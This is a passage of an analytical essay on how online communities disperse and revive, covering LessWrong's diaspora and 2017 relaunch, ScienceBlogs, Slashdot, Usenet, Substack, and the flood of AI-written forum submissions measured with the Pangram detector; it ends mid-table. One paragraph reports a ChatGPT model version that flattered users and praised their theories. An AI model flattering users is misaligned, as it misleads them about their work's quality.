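A community disperses when its members leave a shared forum but go on writing and reading one another in many separate places. The forum's own statistics look the same as they would if the members had stopped altogether, so telling the two cases apart requires following the members after they leave. Suppose ten members each post four times a month on a forum and then move to their own blogs, where they each post three times a month. The forum's output falls from 40 posts a month to none, but the community's falls only to 30.

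### How separate blogs form a network

Blog networks are dispersed from the start. Suppose an economist publishes an argument about rents, and a lawyer who disagrees replies on her own blog with a link to the original. Many blogging programs then notify the economist's site, which adds a link to the reply. Some of the economist's readers follow it, and those who like the lawyer's blog come back. An established blogger can pass readers on to an unknown one in this way.

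Each blog publishes a feed, a file that lists its latest posts in a standard format. A feed reader is a program that checks all the feeds a person has chosen and puts the new posts in one list, so they don't have to visit every blog. The list works like a forum's front page, except that every reader has a different one.

A blog network can't be closed or sold, but nobody is responsible for repairing it. It lasts as long as bloggers keep linking to one another and readers keep checking their feeds.

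### ScienceBlogs and the PepsiCo blog

Some bloggers join company-owned networks to reach more readers. Seed Media Group launched ScienceBlogs in January 2006 with 15 blogs, all by invited writers. In the Center for Health Journalism's *ScienceBlogs and PepsiCo* (2010), one of its bloggers listed technical support, a larger audience and colleagues among the benefits. The bloggers controlled the centre column of each page, while Seed earned money from the top and right-hand side. According to Borkowski (2010), Seed also paid them a little based on their traffic, which for some was enough to cover an internet connection.

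On 6 July 2010 Seed added Food Frontiers, a nutrition blog that PepsiCo sponsored and its scientists wrote. The blog gave PepsiCo its own centre column, with a sidebar disclosing who the writers were. Peter Lipson, a doctor who blogged on the network, still called the arrangement "deceptive", as Knight Science Journalism reported. Adam Bly, who ran Seed, then labelled the blog "Advertorial". According to iMediaEthics' *No Pepsi Blog Please*, he also promised to keep sponsored blogs out of the network's Google News listing. Scientific American's *Further sugary carbonated thoughts* reports that readers were also given a choice of two combined feeds, one without advertorials. These remedies suggest that PepsiCo was benefiting from the feed, news listing and trusted name that the bloggers shared.

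At least two respected science journalists and a handful of scientists left ScienceBlogs within two days, according to the Columbia Journalism Review's *Uproar at ScienceBlogs.com* (2010). Bly took the blog down and apologised on 8 July, according to an update to the article. The science writer Carl Zimmer, who had once blogged on the network, kept a list of those who had gone and called the affair a train wreck in *Oh, Pepsi, What Hast Thou Wrought?*. They included Rebecca Skloot, who wrote a well-known book about the HeLa cell line, and Mark Chu-Carroll, who wrote a blog about mathematics. A Slashdot commenter (2010) said PepsiCo was the final straw for many of them after earlier grievances.

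Powledge noted in *On science blogs this week* that some of the scientists stayed. Journalists probably had more to lose, because journalism's codes of ethics call for keeping news and advertising apart.

In Hirschman's terms, exit made voice more effective here, since Seed gave in once writers had started to leave. But the writers who had left had little reason to return. They could take their blog's title, style and many of its readers to a new address, and lost mainly the shared feed and the company of other bloggers. Chu-Carroll and others soon set up Scientopia, a network run by its own writers. ScienceBlogs shrank, and in January 2015 only 19 of its blogs had published anything in the previous month. It closed at the end of October 2017. The PepsiCo dispute doesn't fully explain this decline, because by then blogs everywhere were losing readers to social media.

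### Google Reader, social media and newsletters

Google Reader was the most popular feed reader. Google announced in March 2013 that it would close the service, citing falling use, and did so on 1 July. Committed readers could export their list of blogs to a rival program in minutes, and one rival, Feedly, said 500,000 people had joined it within two days of the announcement. Blogs probably lost their more casual readers because of the closure, since those readers would have had to choose and learn a new program.

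But use had already fallen. People were increasingly finding things to read through Facebook and Twitter, where links competed with holiday photographs for attention. The companies' software determined who saw each link, so bloggers could no longer count on followers seeing their next post.

Many writers also preferred social media. A LessWrong member suggested in 2016 that people found blogs and forums too official, and felt exposed when they shared their real opinions in front of critics. A Facebook post that only friends can see feels more like talk at a party. On Tumblr, where anyone can read a post, a pseudonym offers some of the same protection.

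Newsletters have since restored part of what feed readers did. Substack, which opened in 2017, emails each post to a writer's subscribers, so writers depend less on a social network's ranking. Writers can charge for subscriptions, and Substack takes 10% of the revenue. If they leave, they can take their email list with them. Readers held about 1 million paid subscriptions in late 2021 and 5 million by March 2025. Writers can also recommend one another's newsletters to new subscribers, much as bloggers used to list their favourite blogs in the margin.

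A few writers earn considerable sums. Gwern Branwen, an independent researcher and long-time LessWrong member, mentioned a figure of $500,000 a year for Scott Alexander in the replies to *sunwillrise's Shortform* (sunwillrise, 2024). At one post every three days, that is about $4,100 a post. A forum that pays nothing can't easily compete. Substack has done less to restore conversation between writers. Each newsletter has its own comment section, which may be open only to paying subscribers, and a reply in another newsletter may reach few of the people who read the original.

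### Where LessWrong's writers went

Slate Star Codex, the blog Alexander started in 2013, became the largest gathering place for LessWrong's members. Alexander could write about politics there, which LessWrong discouraged, and the comments had no voting. Some posts drew more than a thousand comments. Yudkowsky wrote mostly on Facebook, and others went to Tumblr or to private groups.

The organiser of the 2016 survey deliberately looked for respondents in these places, and 3,083 people took part, about twice as many as in the previous survey. *2016 LessWrong Diaspora Survey Analysis Part Two* gives the number who were active in each. The percentages here are shares of the 1,950 people who answered the question, and they could choose more than one place:

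| Place | Active there | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Slate Star Codex | 832 | 43% |
| LessWrong | 353 | 18% |
| Tumblr | 350 | 18% |
| The subreddit for "rational" fiction | 274 | 14% |
| Slate Star Codex's subreddit | 244 | 13% |
| Private groups | 192 | 10% |
| LessWrong's Facebook group | 171 | 9% |
| Other rationalist circles on Facebook | 150 | 8% |
| Twitter | 59 | 3% |

The organiser concluded that the community was alive and well, only not on LessWrong. That seems right, but the survey had reached more places, so the higher turnout isn't evidence that the community had doubled. Most respondents had never posted on LessWrong, so many were probably new readers of the blogs rather than people who had left the site.

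Reading was more concentrated than the table suggests. About 64% of respondents regularly read Slate Star Codex, compared with 13% for LessWrong, but 53% had never heard of Minding Our Way, the blog of Nate Soares, who ran MIRI. Dispersal had replaced one shared site with one very popular blog and many small, lesser-known ones.

Slate Star Codex gave the community something to read in common, but only Alexander decided what appeared there. Readers with their own ideas could post them in the comments or start a blog and hope somebody noticed.

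### Salamon's argument for a single conversation

Anna Salamon, who ran the Center for Applied Rationality, thought this was not good enough. Salamon (2016), in *On the importance of Less Wrong, or another single conversational locus*, argued roughly as follows:

1. Humanity is in great danger and needs exceptionally good thinking to survive.
2. The rationalist and effective altruist communities have a real chance of helping.
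3. To do so, their members must build on one another's thinking about AI safety, the wider world and how to reason.
4. This is easier in a single conversation, where people share a vocabulary and rely on arguments that others have already tested. Someone who points out a mistake can also expect the author to correct it or reply.
5. Such a conversation works better if there is one set of posts that everybody can assume the others have read.
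6. LessWrong used to provide this, and nothing does now.
7. Most of the benefit of writing in a shared place goes to other people, so members should do it partly as a civic duty.

Salamon concluded that members should try to revive LessWrong or build something like it.

The danger to humanity makes it more important to know whether one site is better than many, but it doesn't affect the answer. One commenter doubted that rationalists think well enough to justify reading mainly one another. Someone replied that economists mostly cite other economists, which has not ruined economics. But economists do this across hundreds of journals, so people can evidently build on one another's work without a single venue. Economists do have standard textbooks, though, which supports Salamon's point about common reading.

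A member called Elo offered *Crony Beliefs*, a recent essay on a personal blog, as a counterexample. People throughout the community were already referring to it, so good ideas seemed to spread without a central site. Salamon answered that the spread of ideas was not the main problem. Writers needed to know that others had read a post, and critics needed to believe that an author would eventually have to answer a sound objection.

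Arithmetic supports her claim. If each person has an 80% chance of having read a post, the chance that all five people at a gathering have read it is $0.8^5$, or about 33%. At 95%, it is 77%. The same calculation gives the chance that one reader has read all five earlier posts that an argument relies on. It assumes that the chances are independent, but friends tend to read the same things, so the figure for a real gathering would be higher. Even so, an essay can reach most of a community without writers being able to assume that their readers know it.

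The appeal to civic duty was the weakest part of Salamon's argument. One commenter warned that good writers tend not to be motivated much by duty. Several old members returned after her post, but according to *Thoughts on "Operation Make Less Wrong the single conversational locus", Month 1*, written in January 2017, their burst of activity lasted a week or two. Her argument had more effect later in 2017, when it helped prompt a relaunch that relied on full-time staff.

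### The case for separate sites

Most of the writers who left LessWrong moved to places they controlled. *Thoughts on "Operation Make Less Wrong the single conversational locus", Month 1* points out that on Facebook, the person who starts a discussion can delete annoying comments at once. A personal blog also makes failure less public, whereas on LessWrong everybody could see that one post had earned three points and another 66. A new writer might still have had more readers on LessWrong than on a personal blog, but it didn't feel that way.

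Separate sites also limit the damage that one quarrel can do. While people were discussing Salamon's proposal, a hostile user downvoted at least one comment until LessWrong's software hid it. On a network of blogs, that user would have had to disrupt each blog separately. ScienceBlogs had the same weakness as a forum, because one bad decision by its owner affected every writer.

A blog depends on a single person. In June 2020 Alexander deleted everything on Slate Star Codex, explaining that a *New York Times* reporter intended to publish his full name. The community suddenly lost its most popular reading. *Slate Star Codex*, an archived encyclopedia article, describes the dispute. Alexander later restored the posts, and in January 2021 he moved to Substack under the name Astral Codex Ten. While the blog was down, his readers had other places to talk, so dispersal helped, but less than the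 number of sites would suggest, because so many people relied on one of them.

The third advantage of separate sites is that each can have its own standards. Jacob Falkovich, who liked the consistency of the old LessWrong, said that his blog had a lighter tone, lots of pictures, and posts about basketball statistics and Pokémon. He described a range of options, from strictest to loosest: a single site with high standards for everything, a site that reprinted posts from members' blogs, a site that linked to those posts and hosted the discussion, and a simple list of blogs. Moving towards the list would bring in more writers but make the quality and style less consistent.

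A member called Alexandros thought that strong writers would always want their independence, and favoured a site for sharing links, like Hacker News. Another writer said that a small blog might prefer links over reprints because search engines may rank the copy on the bigger site above the original, and because people who can read everything on LessWrong have no reason to subscribe to the blog.

LessWrong's members had little success with this approach, although it seems to combine the advantages of both. One member started an email digest of posts from other blogs in March 2015 and let it lapse after a few weeks. Another created a subreddit for the same purpose, but it never caught on. When people shared links on LessWrong itself, some readers disliked being sent away from the site and its comments. Hacker News works because millions of people already look at its front page. A new link site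 has to attract readers before bloggers have much reason to care about it, and a new forum has the same problem.

### What dispersal costs

Dispersal probably leads people to repeat old arguments. When a newcomer to LessWrong asked a basic philosophical question, regulars could point to the relevant essay in Yudkowsky's Sequences. One reader complained that commenters on Slate Star Codex were asking what falsification meant. In the 2016 survey, 23% of respondents had read all or almost all of the Sequences, down from about 28% in 2014, and 10% had never heard of them. The share may have fallen only because the survey reached more people who had never used LessWrong.

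Shared reading can also keep mistakes from being corrected. Another member had often seen people referred to an essay in the Sequences, where they found their own objection unanswered in the comments. Shared reading saves time if somebody keeps it up to date, but otherwise it mainly lets regulars avoid thinking about objections.

Dispersal may leave more objections unanswered, as Salamon feared, but this is harder to establish. An author may never see criticism posted on a separate blog, and the author's readers may not notice the lack of a reply. But authors on a shared site ignore critics too. Researchers could collect critical posts from LessWrong and the surrounding blogs, and compare how often the person criticised replied within a month.

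Dispersal probably hurts outsiders most. One long-standing member described a friend who wanted to tell rationalists about a new book. In earlier years the friend could have posted on LessWrong, but by 2016 a post there would have reached few people, and the friend needed an insider who knew which blogs, Facebook groups and Tumblr accounts mattered. A reader who had followed the community since before LessWrong existed said he felt left behind because he had no time for the socialising it took just to find out where people were writing.

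Private groups and chat services leave newcomers even less to read. Branwen has struggled to find old comments on Discord, a chat service with good search tools, because it is so hard to remember the exact words to search for. Someone who never saw the comments would find it even harder to guess them.

Branwen doesn't think LessWrong should try to win back its old writers. In the discussion that sunwillrise started, he said it would be odd if people who were writing there in 2015 were still writing there as much in 2025. His own site lets him design a page around a particular story, and the more he adds to the site, the more reason he has to keep adding. He was more concerned about the lack of younger writers, on LessWrong and elsewhere. People used to progress from short comments to long ones, then to full posts and finally to their own sites, but he thinks social media and chat services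 have blocked this route. Ben Pace, one of LessWrong's staff, explained the old writers' absence more simply, saying that most people don't keep up a blog for ten years.

A shared venue doesn't automatically produce new writers either. In 2014 a commenter on *[Meta] The Decline of Discussion* complained that LessWrong gave frequent commenters no encouragement to attempt anything more ambitious. But LessWrong did give them an audience. Alexander was already one of its most popular writers when he started Slate Star Codex, so thousands of people knew his work. Someone who started a blog then without that audience would have found it much harder to get a first hundred readers.

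## Renewal: LessWrong's relaunch compared with other attempts

Anna Salamon's appeal brought old members back to LessWrong for a week or two. The 2017 relaunch, which differed from the appeal mainly in having paid staff and new software, had a lasting effect. Slashdot's owners and a group of Usenet volunteers also attempted a renewal, meaning a deliberate effort to restore a declining venue, but had much less success.

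Some members doubted that LessWrong needed reviving. *LessWrong 2.0*, a discussion from before the relaunch, compared the site to a booster rocket, which lifts its payload and then falls away. On this view, the site had done its job once its best members moved on to research or their own blogs. Oliver Habryka, who led the relaunch, disagreed. He thought that any forum declines unless somebody looks after it, and said that people who asked why LessWrong had declined should instead ask why it would have succeeded.

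### Putting somebody in charge

Yudkowsky and his colleagues at MIRI stopped maintaining LessWrong around 2012, according to Lightcone, and no one clearly took over. Alexandros, the member who favoured a link-sharing site, complained that he couldn't tell who owned LessWrong because the top of the page carried three organisations' logos. Habryka lost several months because he expected Arbital, another website project, to solve the problem, though Arbital had never really promised to.

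The old software made this worse. Almost every developer who tried to work on its Reddit-based code gave up, according to *Welcome to Lesswrong 2.0*, the plan for the relaunch. Habryka estimated that adding a simple feature such as link posts would have taken three weeks of getting permissions and training a contractor. He wrote new software from scratch, and could then build the same feature in an afternoon.

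In 2017 Matthew Graves, who worked part-time on the project from MIRI, received final authority over the site, while Habryka and Ben Pace worked on it full-time. They started with $90,000, of which $80,000 came from the Centre for Effective Altruism (CEA) and the rest from one donor. They agreed to let members who had at least 1,000 karma in September 2017 decide by vote whether the new site should replace the old one. If the members voted no, the old site would probably become an archive. The vote took place in March 2018, and the new site moved to LessWrong's address.

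### What each change was meant to fix

Scott Alexander listed many reasons for LessWrong's decline, including its division into two sections, "Main" for important essays and "Discussion" for everything else. Most people weren't confident enough to post in Main, so nearly everything went into Discussion, which showed the newest posts first. Some of those who did post in Main were newcomers who didn't know its standards, and the site displayed their work to everyone. Experienced members came to see LessWrong as a place where only beginners posted, which gave them another reason to stay away.

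Habryka proposed separating publishing from promotion. A new post would appear first on its author's own page, where followers could find it. Moderators and members with high karma could then promote it to the front page, and the staff would choose the best posts to email to subscribers. A beginner could therefore publish a weak essay without it being shown to every reader.

He compared beginners to undergraduates, who have naive ideas and need somebody to explain what is wrong with those ideas. The site's top commenters told him it took them three to six months to feel comfortable commenting often, and six to eight months to feel comfortable posting often. If it takes half a year to learn the norms, a growing forum will always contain many people who haven't learned them yet.

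Reviewing newcomers' first posts is stricter than keeping them off the front page, because moderators can reject them altogether. The staff tightened the review in 2023, when many people were arriving to talk about AI, and have relied on it more since AI-written submissions became common. It protects against dilution but risks turning away well-meaning newcomers, as Wikipedia did.

Weighted votes were meant to give the most trusted members more influence over what others read, and to make fake accounts less useful to people like Eugine_Nier. In the first version, a vote counted for the logarithm, to base 5, of the voter's karma:

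$$w = \log_5 K.$$

A member with 5 karma had a vote worth 1, one with 125 karma had a vote worth 3, and one with 3,125 karma had a vote worth 5. The last had 625 times as much karma as the first but only five times the voting power, so six members with 5 karma could outvote one with 3,125.

In the comments on *Welcome to Lesswrong 2.0*, a reader objected that karma rewards quantity more than quality. A hundred comments that earn 2 points each bring in 200 karma, while five essays that earn 30 points each bring in only 150. The reader suggested a different formula:

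$$K = \frac{(U - 3D)\,P^{0.3}}{R},$$

where $U$ and $D$ are a member's upvotes and downvotes, $P$ is the number of posts and comments, and $R$ is the number of times people have read them. Under this formula, someone who wrote ten times as much at the same standard would have about twice the karma instead of ten times as much. But dividing by $R$ would penalise an article that attracted many outside readers who didn't vote. Somebody else defended the link with quantity, because it makes it slower for a banned member to build up a new account. LessWrong kept a simple running total.

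The old site had only a few moderators at a time, and their crude tools led to burnout and quarrels. They were also slow to act on mass downvoting. The new software was meant to let moderators see who had voted for what and cancel an abuser's votes. Habryka and his colleagues also planned a large group of trusted members, the "Sunshine Regiment", who could hide comments and pause arguments. That plan would have been closer to Slashdot's system, but paid staff have since made most of the difficult decisions.

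To win back bloggers, the team let trusted authors automatically copy posts from their own sites to LessWrong and moderate the comments on them there. This gave writers some of the control they had left the site to get, though it couldn't give them their own audience or income.

Habryka thought the community's biggest problem was that it no longer built on its earlier work. He would forget an excellent Facebook discussion within a week, and even if he remembered it, it had no title and was hard to link to. He compared the community to a physics profession with no journals and a single textbook, about ten years old. The new front page therefore gave a permanent place to Yudkowsky's Sequences, a collection of Alexander's essays and, at first, Yudkowsky's Harry Potter novel. Members could compile their own sequences, and the software recorded how much of each one a reader had finished. These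 collections were also meant to provide the common reading that Salamon wanted.

Since 2019 members have held a yearly review, in which they write assessments of posts at least a year old and vote on the best. A fixed set of classics would have gone out of date, as the Sequences had. The year's delay lets people ask whether they ever used an idea, whereas Slashdot moderators had to judge a comment within hours or nobody would see it. Lightcone reports that Evan Hubinger, who leads a safety team at Anthropic, credits a LessWrong guide to another researcher's plans with helping to draw him into safety work. Readers couldn't have known this when they first voted on the guide.

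None of these changes dealt with Alexander's main worry. He thought Yudkowsky had been unusually good at making philosophy, self-help and mathematics feel like one subject, and that when other people wrote about them, readers who cared about one were bored by the rest. Habryka replied that several other members, including Alexander, could write well on the same range of topics. But Alexander already had his own blog. Another member thought the plan also overlooked the loss of clever people who had enjoyed arguing with one another.

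### LessWrong's activity from 2017 to 2026

According to Lightcone, LessWrong's activity in 2016 was about 25% of its 2015 peak, though LessWrong's own wiki dates the peak to 2011–13. Lightcone also puts activity in November 2024 at four to five times the 2017 level and about twice the old peak, which implies that the 2017 level was 40–50% of the peak. Either activity nearly doubled between 2016 and 2017 or, more likely, the figures come from different measures. Activity clearly recovered, but the exact size of the recovery is uncertain.

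Most of the growth came some time after the relaunch. Ruben Bloom, a staff member, wrote in *A Brief History of LessWrong* (2019) that activity had recovered from the decline of 2015–16 and then remained steady.

In an outside evaluation, *Shallow evaluations of longtermist organizations* (2021), Nuño Sempere counted the new members who went on to earn a lot of karma and concluded that LessWrong's recovery was real, even though recent members had had less time to earn it. About ten highly engaged people were joining each year. Sempere also tried to estimate how much research the site produced, assuming that 100 votes on posts represented two weeks of a researcher's time. Members cast about 40,000 votes on posts in 2020, equivalent to 800 weeks of work, or about 17 years at four weeks to the month. LessWrong had about six staff, so each seemed to support the output of nearly three researchers.

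The rate used to convert votes into research is a guess, which Sempere called a rough approximation. He also asked whether people would have written many of the posts elsewhere. This matters because about a quarter of the most upvoted posts came from MIRI employees, who were paid to do research anyway. If only a third of the 17 years of research depended on LessWrong, the site produced slightly less research than its staff could have done in the same time.

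LessWrong's sessions and page views rose by about 65% in 2025, according to Lightcone Infrastructure. The site had about 22 million page views that year, compared with an average of 6.5 million a year between 2009 and early 2017. But the number of users nearly doubled, so the average user viewed roughly a sixth fewer pages. Many of the new users probably followed a link, read one post and left. AI chatbots were sending the site hundreds or thousands of visitors a day.

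There is much less information about 2026. Similarweb (2026), a company that estimates web traffic, ranked LessWrong 38,129th among the world's websites in January, but one ranking can't show a trend. In November, DirectedEvolution (2026), who used to write for the site regularly, wrote in *No comment* that members had noticed the site declining and filling up with posts about AI. DirectedEvolution suspected several causes, including competition from Substack and chatbots, and an Eternal September of people who came for AI and had no interest in rationality.

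DirectedEvolution thought the most important loss was of engaged readers, because the site's top authors commented on one another's posts less than they once had. This is an impression, but researchers could easily check it by counting those comments year by year. It fits the shortage of commenters just after the relaunch. More visitors would not necessarily reverse the loss, because the best writers may not want to talk to them.

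### Inkhaven: a month of daily posts

In November 2025 Lightcone tried to increase the supply of writing directly. Forty-one writers paid to spend the month at Inkhaven, a residency on the organisation's campus in Berkeley, where they had to publish a blog post every day. At that rate they would have written about 1,230 posts between them. They put about 212 on LessWrong, out of 748 posts on the site that month. (Lightcone Infrastructure's account gives the month as November 2026, which must be a misprint because it appeared in December 2025.)

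The residents' posts averaged 50 karma, compared with 27.8 for everyone else's, and made up 11 of the month's top 20. Lightcone said the residents' posts were about twice as likely as others to reach the top 20, but by its own figures they were about three times as likely (about 5.2% compared with 1.7%).

The result is surprising, since people who must publish every day have little time to revise. It suggests that many good writers have more to say than they normally publish, and that a deadline and some company are enough to get them to publish it. But karma is a poor measure of quality here. The residents had chosen to pay for a month of writing, so they were probably already more skilled and committed than the average member, and some already had followers. They also lived and worked alongside one another and the site's staff, and people tend to read and upvote what their friends write.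 If 11 people at the residency each gave a post an upvote worth 2 points, those votes alone would add 22 karma, almost exactly the difference between the two averages.

One member found September's most popular posts uninspired and thought they catered to the broadest taste on the site, while November's covered a wider and more interesting range of topics. The member also thought the best discussion had moved from short notes back to full posts. The comparison was not careful, since the member admitted to having read fewer of the November posts.

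A better test would compare each resident's posts with the same person's earlier work, leaving out votes from other residents and staff. The yearly review will also help, because members will vote on posts from 2025 long after the residency ended. If the residents' posts do much worse in the review than their karma predicts, the November votes were partly due to friendship or excitement.

DirectedEvolution is sceptical of paying for posts and cites Inkhaven as an example, although its residents paid rather than being paid. The criticism applies better to commissions. People who had liked DirectedEvolution's free posts offered money for new ones on subjects they chose, and were often disappointed with the results, which was one reason DirectedEvolution stopped writing regularly. Inkhaven let writers choose their own subjects, which may be why it worked better. It also gave them readers in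 the same building, but only for a month.

### Slashdot's redesign and Usenet's board

Slashdot's attempt at renewal failed because its owner, Dice, tried to replace a design that members liked. Dice wanted a more modern design that would appeal to a wider audience. The new version, called Beta, had larger pictures and more empty space, and its comment section lacked many features that regular members used. In February 2014 Slashdot began showing Beta to a quarter of logged-out visitors. Members filled unrelated discussions with complaints and organised a week-long boycott. Dice kept the old design available and eventually dropped Beta.

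By then some members had left. Within weeks of the first protests they had opened SoylentNews, which used an old, freely available version of Slashdot's software and kept its reader moderation. Volunteers have run the site since. It nearly shut down in 2023 before a group of members took responsibility for it. It still publishes stories but has remained far smaller than Slashdot.

SoylentNews had committed founders and software that its members loved, but these weren't enough to make it grow. Bringing back Slashdot's old comment section didn't help the site compete with Reddit as a source of news. The founders may not have minded, since they cared more about giving an existing group a home, which they did, than about attracting a large audience.

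Habryka was more careful than Dice. He interviewed dozens of users, opened the new site for testing, and promised a vote before replacing the old one. His job was also easier, because few people still used LessWrong in 2017 and hardly anyone liked its software. Slashdot's members, by contrast, were still writing thousands of comments a day and had a lot to lose. A nearly empty site may be easier to rebuild than one in gradual decline, provided that enough former members still care about it.

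Usenet's volunteers faced a different difficulty, because they had very little power. The Big-8 Management Board keeps the official list of newsgroups in Usenet's eight main categories, such as "comp" for computing and "sci" for science. It had been inactive for years when Jason Evans and Tristan Miller revived it in 2020. The new board dealt with neglected newsgroups, including some where nobody could approve new messages because the moderators had disappeared. It also began creating newsgroups again, including one in 2021 for Gemini, a system for publishing simple pages without most features of the modern web.

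These repairs were useful, but no general revival followed. The board can only recommend creating or removing a newsgroup, and each server's administrator decides whether to agree. It can't delete spam, ban anyone or improve the programs people use to read messages. Spam sent through Google's service flooded many newsgroups in 2023 and subsided only because Google disconnected from Usenet the following February. The board now maintains the list of newsgroups, but nobody can manage Usenet as a whole the way Habryka's team manages LessWrong.

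### Did the relaunch cause the recovery?

LessWrong recovered after its relaunch, but other changes may have contributed. Yudkowsky returned with a new book, donors gave more money, and later AI became one of the most discussed subjects in the world. Selection also makes the effect of a relaunch hard to judge. People tend to relaunch a site when activity is at its lowest, and from there it can only rise or stop. Many relaunches have probably failed without anyone writing about them.

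Each explanation predicts a different pattern:

| Possible cause | What we would expect to see |
|---|---|
| New software and moderation | Growth soon after each change, and on other forums that adopted the same software |
| The boom in AI | Growth mainly after late 2022, and mainly in posts about AI |
| The return of known writers | More activity on their posts, and a fall when they stop |
| Money | Growth that follows changes in the budget, whatever the staff spend it on |

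The timing rules out the AI boom as the cause of the original recovery. OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, three years after Bloom described LessWrong's activity as recovered and more than a year after Sempere agreed. AI safety was already growing as a field, and several of the site's most prominent posts in early 2021 were about it. But Sempere found that only about 3 of the 14 people who had joined since the start of 2019 and earned more than 500 karma worked for organisations linked to effective altruism, so the new members were not mostly professional researchers sharing their work. The boom explains the growth after 2022 much better. Researchers could test this by counting posts and comments on subjects other than AI by people who had joined before ChatGPT's release. If those stayed flat while everything else rose, AI brought most of the later growth.

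Well-known writers probably helped at the start. The relaunch coincided with the release of Yudkowsky's book *Inadequate Equilibria*, which he posted on the site chapter by chapter, according to the EA Forum's history of LessWrong. Visitors in late 2017 may have come for the book and barely noticed the software. However, activity remained steady after the book was finished, and the earlier appeal had shown that old members would not stay long on the old site. Records of what returning members did first would help clarify the book's effect. If most began by commenting on Yudkowsky's chapters and then left, the book caused only a temporary rise.

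The effect of money is harder to separate from that of the relaunch because money paid for the staff. According to Lightcone, the project began with $90,000, and a later budget gave $1.4 million a year to LessWrong and related software, including $1.3 million for staff. The site had its busiest year in 2025 even though several large funders had cut their support, so traffic doesn't simply follow funding. But a site can run for some time on work that earlier grants paid for. We also don't know what would have happened if the donors had spent the same amount on writers.

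The EA Forum provides a partial test of the effect of LessWrong's new software. CEA's *EA Forum 2.0 Initial Announcement* explains that CEA decided in 2018 to move the forum to LessWrong's new code because the forum's own technology was about to become obsolete. The two sites then had similar software but different staff, subjects and leading writers. A sharp rise in activity on the EA Forum just after the move would be good evidence that the software helped, though not conclusive, because CEA had taken over running the forum only the year before. Software alone doesn't explain what happened later, when the sites still shared much of their code. The EA Forum's activity declined after the November 2022 collapse of FTX, a cryptocurrency exchange whose founder was a major donor to effective altruism, while LessWrong went on to have its busiest year.

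Design does seem to matter in smaller ways. LessWrong had a section for short, informal posts for years before many people used it. Habryka says it took off in 2023, after the staff, with help from the EA Forum's developers, found a way to make the best posts visible without making every one feel important. The AI boom was also bringing in new members then, so the fairest comparison would cover only people already active in 2022. If they began writing many more short posts in the weeks after the change, the design was probably responsible.

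The relaunch was probably necessary for LessWrong's recovery, since the site would likely have been archived otherwise. Having someone in charge who could keep fixing the site probably mattered more than any one feature, but so many features arrived together in 2017 that their separate effects are almost impossible to measure. The yearly review is easier to study because it started two years later and has a cut-off. Posts that just make the list of winners should be about as good as those that just miss it. If the posts just above the cut-off attract many more readers and links over the following year than those just below it, the review is helping members build on old work. Otherwise, it mostly serves as a prize for the authors.

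## AI-written submissions and the loss of effort as a filter

When Oliver Habryka rebuilt LessWrong in 2017, people who wanted to post there had to do the writing themselves. A plausible 1,500-word essay might take an evening or a weekend, so most people with a passing thought about AI didn't bother. The effort required kept out many careless submissions without any work from the moderators. Language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, can produce an essay of that length in about a minute.

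Suppose 1,000 people a month have an idea for a forum post. If writing it up takes five hours, perhaps 50 of them submit one, and 25 of those posts are worth publishing. If AI cuts the time to five minutes, perhaps 500 submit one, and 40 are worth publishing. The forum gains 15 good posts from people who were too busy or wrote too slowly before. But the share of good submissions falls from half to 8%, and moderators who spend five minutes on each need about 42 hours a month instead of four. The posts may also be worse than what the same people would have written themselves, because people often notice the holes in an idea while writing it down.

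AI-written submissions pose a different problem from an ordinary influx of newcomers. The Eternal September brought people to Usenet who didn't know its customs but could learn them. Someone who pastes a moderator's correction into a chatbot and posts the answer may learn nothing. Teaching newcomers works only if enough of them stay and teach others, so time spent correcting people who reply this way is mostly wasted.

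Readers also find it harder to recognise a weak post. A confused beginner's confusion usually shows in the first paragraph, whereas generated text is fluent throughout. A moderator who wrote the policy that the EA Forum updated in July 2026 had seen many posts that looked worth reading but contained only a couple of bullet points' worth of ideas, or none. Usenet's volunteers could recognise spam by counting copies, without reading it, but that method doesn't work when every essay is different.

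### What LessWrong receives

New content on LessWrong more than tripled in 2025, and the number of rejected posts jumped in March. Lightcone Infrastructure blamed the jump on a version of GPT-4o, the model then behind ChatGPT, that flattered its users. This is plausible, because people will submit posts if a chatbot praises their theories and recommends LessWrong as a place to discuss them. But OpenAI released the most notorious flattering version in late April, after the jump, and withdrew it within days. LessWrong also published its first policy on AI writing in March, so moderators may have rejected posts they would previously have let through.

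The staff rebuilt the screen they use to review submissions, modelling it on a fast email program, and estimate that this cut review time by about 40%. If submissions triple and each takes 60% as long to review, the total work still rises by 80%.

The best figures on who is sending AI-written posts come from *I spent $715 trying to claim the Pangram bounty* (Ruby, 2026), by Ruben Bloom, a member of LessWrong's staff who posts as Ruby. For each year, Bloom ran 80 posts by new users and 80 by established users through Pangram, a commercial AI-writing detector. Pangram flagged 16% of the new users' posts and 3% of the established users' posts in 2024, compared with 74% and 6% in 2026.

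The rise among new users is far too large to be chance. The 2026 figure is based on 80 posts, so its margin of error runs from about 64% to 83%. Among established users, the rise is from two or three posts to about five, which could easily be chance. Their low rate is also partly due to moderation, since people become established by getting posts past moderators who use the same detector.

The percentage of flagged posts can rise even if nearly as many newcomers write their own first posts as before. Suppose new users submitted 100 posts a month in 2024 and 300 in 2026. Ruby's percentages would then imply that the number of unflagged posts fell only from 84 to 78, but moderators would have to find those 78 among 300 posts, instead of 84 among 100. Yearly counts of new users' submissions would show whether this happened.

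### How often the detector is wrong

Some people whose posts Pangram flags insist that they did not use AI. To check whether they might be right, Ruby tested the program on old LessWrong writing, hoping to win a bounty for finding an error. Ruby picked passages that seemed likely to be wrongly flagged. Pangram flagged none of the 1,226 from before 2020, which came from 658 authors and were 100 to 1,000 words long. It also flagged none of another 631 passages from 2020 to 2022, nearly all posted before ChatGPT came out.

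Even a detector that makes mistakes can get through a test without one. If it wrongly flags a proportion $p$ of human passages, the chance that it flags none of $n$ passages is $(1-p)^n$. Setting that chance to 5% gives a useful upper limit:

$$(1-p)^n = 0.05 \quad \text{gives} \quad p \approx \frac{3}{n}.$$

Statisticians call this the rule of three. For 1,226 passages the limit is 0.24%, so Pangram probably makes fewer than one mistake in 400 on writing of this kind. The calculation treats the passages as independent, but passages by the same person tend to be alike. Counting each author only once raises the limit to about 0.46%.

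Pangram's makers claim an error rate of one in 10,000. It would take about 30,000 passages without a mistake to confirm that in the same way. *Scanning for Pangram errors*, by the organiser of a small community for readers of romance novels, explains the claim as meaning that a flagged text has only a one in 10,000 chance of being human. This is a common misunderstanding. The error rate is the share of human texts that the program flags, while the chance that a flagged text is human also depends on how many people are writing their own. The difference matters on LessWrong, as this example shows. It uses Ruby's percentages for 2026, an error rate of 0.25% and the generous assumption that Pangram catches all AI writing:

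| | New users | Established users |
|---|---|---|
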